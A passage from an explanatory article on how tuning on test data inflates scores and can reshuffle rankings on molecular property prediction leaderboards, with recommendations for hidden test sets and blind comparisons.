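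Koleiev and colleagues also found two leading entries whose author had apparently tuned on test data by accident. A faulty function call had put some test molecules into the validation set. After they corrected it, one model fell from first to third and the other from second to eighth.

Some of these test sets are very small. *A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026) lists 475 molecules in the liver-damage data, and the leaderboard holds out a fifth of them, about 95, for testing. If about half of those are harmful, an AUC near 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.04. Tuning on this test set raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.94. For predicting inhibition of the liver enzyme CYP2C9, a task with about 2,400 test molecules, tuning on the test set changed neither the score of 0.79 nor the rank of fifth.

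#### When each result applies

The two studies don't contradict each other, because the 18 models that gained places in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment were in the same situation as Koleiev and colleagues' test-tuned entries. Rankings hold when all the competitors tune on the same test set in similar ways and with similar budgets, and when the models differ by more than the noise. Even then, the scores are too high, so they aren't comparable with scores from tuning that didn't use the test set.

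A public leaderboard rarely meets those conditions. Readers usually can't tell who tuned on the test data or how many settings they tried. The searches may also be more aggressive than trying 30 random settings. Koleiev and colleagues chose among more than 20 kinds of molecular description and then used Bayesian optimization, which picks each new setting based on earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues say that kind of search could overfit more than theirs did.

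A stable ranking also doesn't make a significance test valid. Both pairs of models that changed places had nearly equal scores, and close comparisons are the ones that need a test. If a developer tuned model A on the held-out examples, a p-value computed from them is invalid even if model B's developer did the same, because the selection biases in the two scores may not cancel.

Koleiev and colleagues recommend that leaderboards hide their test sets, fix and number each version of the data, and have competitors submit working models instead of scores. A laboratory can do something similar on a small scale by giving the labels of its held-out cells to a colleague who takes no part in development. After A and B are final, the colleague returns one comparison with its interval.
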